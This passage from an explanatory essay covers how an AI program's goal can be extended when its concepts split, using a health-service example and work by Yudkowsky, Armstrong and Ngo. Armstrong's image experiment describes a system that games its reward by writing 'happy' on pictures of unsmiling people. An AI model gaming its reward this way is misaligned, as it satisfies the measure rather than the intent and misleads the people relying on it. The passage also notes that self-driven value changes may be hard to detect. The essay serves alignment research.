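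The article briefly considers what might happen if people had valued both the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as warmth, then learned that the two were different things. They might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warm things. Or the discovery might change how they felt about one of them, and it would not be obvious which should keep the value they had placed on warmth.

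For the health service, the default is that loss and suffering both inherit the badness of harm. This is already useful, because it rules out the conclusion that harm was never real and that the goal can lapse. But it doesn't say how much badness each inherits. Arbital adds that a rescued goal should agree with most of what people thought before, so a broken leg must come out about as bad as ever. Suppose the service rates a broken leg at 10 and the leg involves one unit of loss and one of suffering. If *l* and *s* are the badness of a unit of each, then

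*l* + *s* = 10

This is true if both are 5, and also if one is 9 and the other 1. More examples of broken legs don't help, because each gives the same equation. Only a case with different proportions of loss and suffering could give a second equation, and the old goal was unclear about those cases.

The answer may also depend on how far back the rescue goes. Suppose the service had written a policy that defines harm as loss alone. Suffering doesn't count if the service rescues the policy, but it probably does if the service goes back to the concern for patients that led it to write the policy. Yudkowsky thinks it is right to go back when a theory rested on a factual mistake, as when someone who believed that goodness was whatever God wanted stops believing in God. For cases with no such mistake, he lists several possible rules but doesn't choose between them.

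### Several heirs

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, separates three things that the word "crisis" combines. A learner's concepts may break down when its model of the world changes, which he calls model splintering. Its goal may then break down too, because the goal was stated in those concepts. The remedy, which he calls concept extrapolation, is to extend the old concept, and with it the goal, to the new situation. The distinction matters because a learner's concepts can break down while its goal stays intact. For example, a program whose goal was to keep its patients' records tidy could learn that harm is two things and carry on as before.

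In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes gives rise to only one new concept and sometimes to several. For example, temperature in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold both come from the everyday idea of heat.

Armstrong's own experiments used pictures. In one set, smiling people had the word "happy" written across the image and unsmiling people had "sad". A system that earns a reward for "happy" pictures has no way to determine whether the smile or the word earned it. Once the system can change the text, it can earn its reward by writing "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Armstrong wants the system to detect that two features it had treated as one no longer occur together, and to produce several candidates for what its goal might be.

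In another task, images with one zero above another are labelled "zero", and images with one 1 above another are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could equally well use the upper left curve of a zero, or any of hundreds of other details. Unlabelled images determine which of these candidates, and how many, are worth considering. If some show a zero above a 1, the system learns that the top and bottom digits can differ.

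With this method, the program would detect that some patients in its records have loss alone and others suffering alone, and would give the health service two candidate goals, "prevent loss" and "prevent suffering". This is safer than de Blanc's method in one respect, because the program doesn't implicitly treat resemblance as a measure of importance. But the candidate goals depend on which patients are in the records. If the records had instead covered people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't mind it, the program would have divided suffering into sensation and unpleasantness and might never have separated out loss.

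Someone also has to choose between the candidates. Armstrong mentions several ways to do this, such as asking people, estimating what they would say under better conditions, or starting from their views about what their values should be like. He says nobody knows which will work best, and that experiments are more likely than theory to show which. He doesn't think human value has a true essence to discover. If he is right, there may be no correct exchange rate between loss and suffering, although some rates would still be much worse than others.

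### Values that change as understanding grows

So far, someone else has had to repair the program's goal, but a learner might also reorganise its own values. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines this process as learning to represent old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The learner has to balance simplicity against conservatism, meaning keeping its existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity a lot of weight. They start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, even where this conflicts with some of those intuitions.

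In another of his examples, many people in Western countries have come to see other moral concerns, such as loyalty and purity, as important mainly because they prevent harm. They are less likely than others to condemn a strange act that harms nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it. Because so many of their moral judgments depend on harm, they would also have more to reconsider if the word split.

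Ngo points out that simplicity depends on the concepts a learner already has, so splitting a concept could make a goal less simple. While the program had a single concept of harm, "reduce harm" was about as simple as a goal can be. After the split, "reduce suffering" is simpler than "reduce loss and suffering, in a proportion of three to two". A program that strongly favored simplicity might drop loss altogether, while one that favored conservatism would keep both. Ngo expects early advanced AI systems to be more conservative than people because they will have less need to save on memory and data. He also thinks such changes would be hard to predict or detect.

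He also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources in general may come to value only money if it is then trained where money is the only resource. Similarly, a program trained only on injuries that hurt might come to care only about pain.

People are the obvious model for handling such changes well, and Armstrong finds one example encouraging. The American founders wrote that "all men are created equal" without having votes for women in mind, but later generations extended the principle to women by fairly natural steps. Yet he doubts that people generally keep their values stable when their concepts change. Contraception, for example, separated sex from having children. Many people now think that enjoying sex without having children is consistent with what people had always valued. Others disagree, and a survey taken before contraception would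 probably have produced mixed answers. Armstrong suspects that people decide in hindsight that the values that survived were their true values.

The same thing could happen at the health service. If the program settled on suffering as the meaning of "harm" and the staff worked with that meaning for ten years, they might sincerely say that they had meant suffering all along. Their agreement would be poor evidence that the program had chosen correctly. The service would do better to record, before the change, what staff and patients say about cases that involve only loss or only suffering.

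### Acting only on what every reading approves

Field counts an old sentence as true only if it holds on every reading, which suggests a more cautious policy. The health service could approve a project only if it reduces harm on every reading, compared with doing nothing. In the budget example, this policy would allow spending 12 units or dividing 30 equally, but not spending 30 mainly on preventing loss. It would also rule out ending suffering by ending lives. The program can follow this policy without weighing loss against suffering, and doing so avoids the worst mistakes.

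But the rule also excludes much ordinary medicine. An operation that saves a patient's life and leaves them sore for a week prevents an enormous loss but adds a little suffering, so the service couldn't perform it. Doing nothing always passes, even though patients would die. The rule often doesn't rank the projects that do pass. With 30 units, the service could prevent 20 units of each kind of harm, or 35 of loss and 5 of suffering, and neither plan is better on both readings.

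These problems grow with the number of readings. If projects are as likely to help as to hurt on each reading, and the readings are independent, a quarter of projects pass with two readings and about one in a thousand with ten. More pass if the readings tend to agree. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that utility functions are problematic when independent objectives can't be reduced to one another. The every-reading rule avoids this problem only by leaving many decisions unmade. It also protects people only against harm on the listed readings. If harm later split a third way, projects the service had approved as safe might turn out to be harmful on the new reading.

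A looser version would allow a project if it does more good than harm under every reasonable weighting. Suppose the service knows only that a unit of suffering matters between a tenth as much and ten times as much as a unit of loss. An operation that prevents 100 units of loss and causes 5 of suffering passes even if suffering matters ten times as much, because 100 − 10 × 5 = 50. A treatment that prolongs a dying patient's life, preventing 10 units of loss and causing 5 of suffering, passes at equal weights but fails if suffering matters ten times as much (10 − 10 × 5 = −40), so the service would have to ask the patient.
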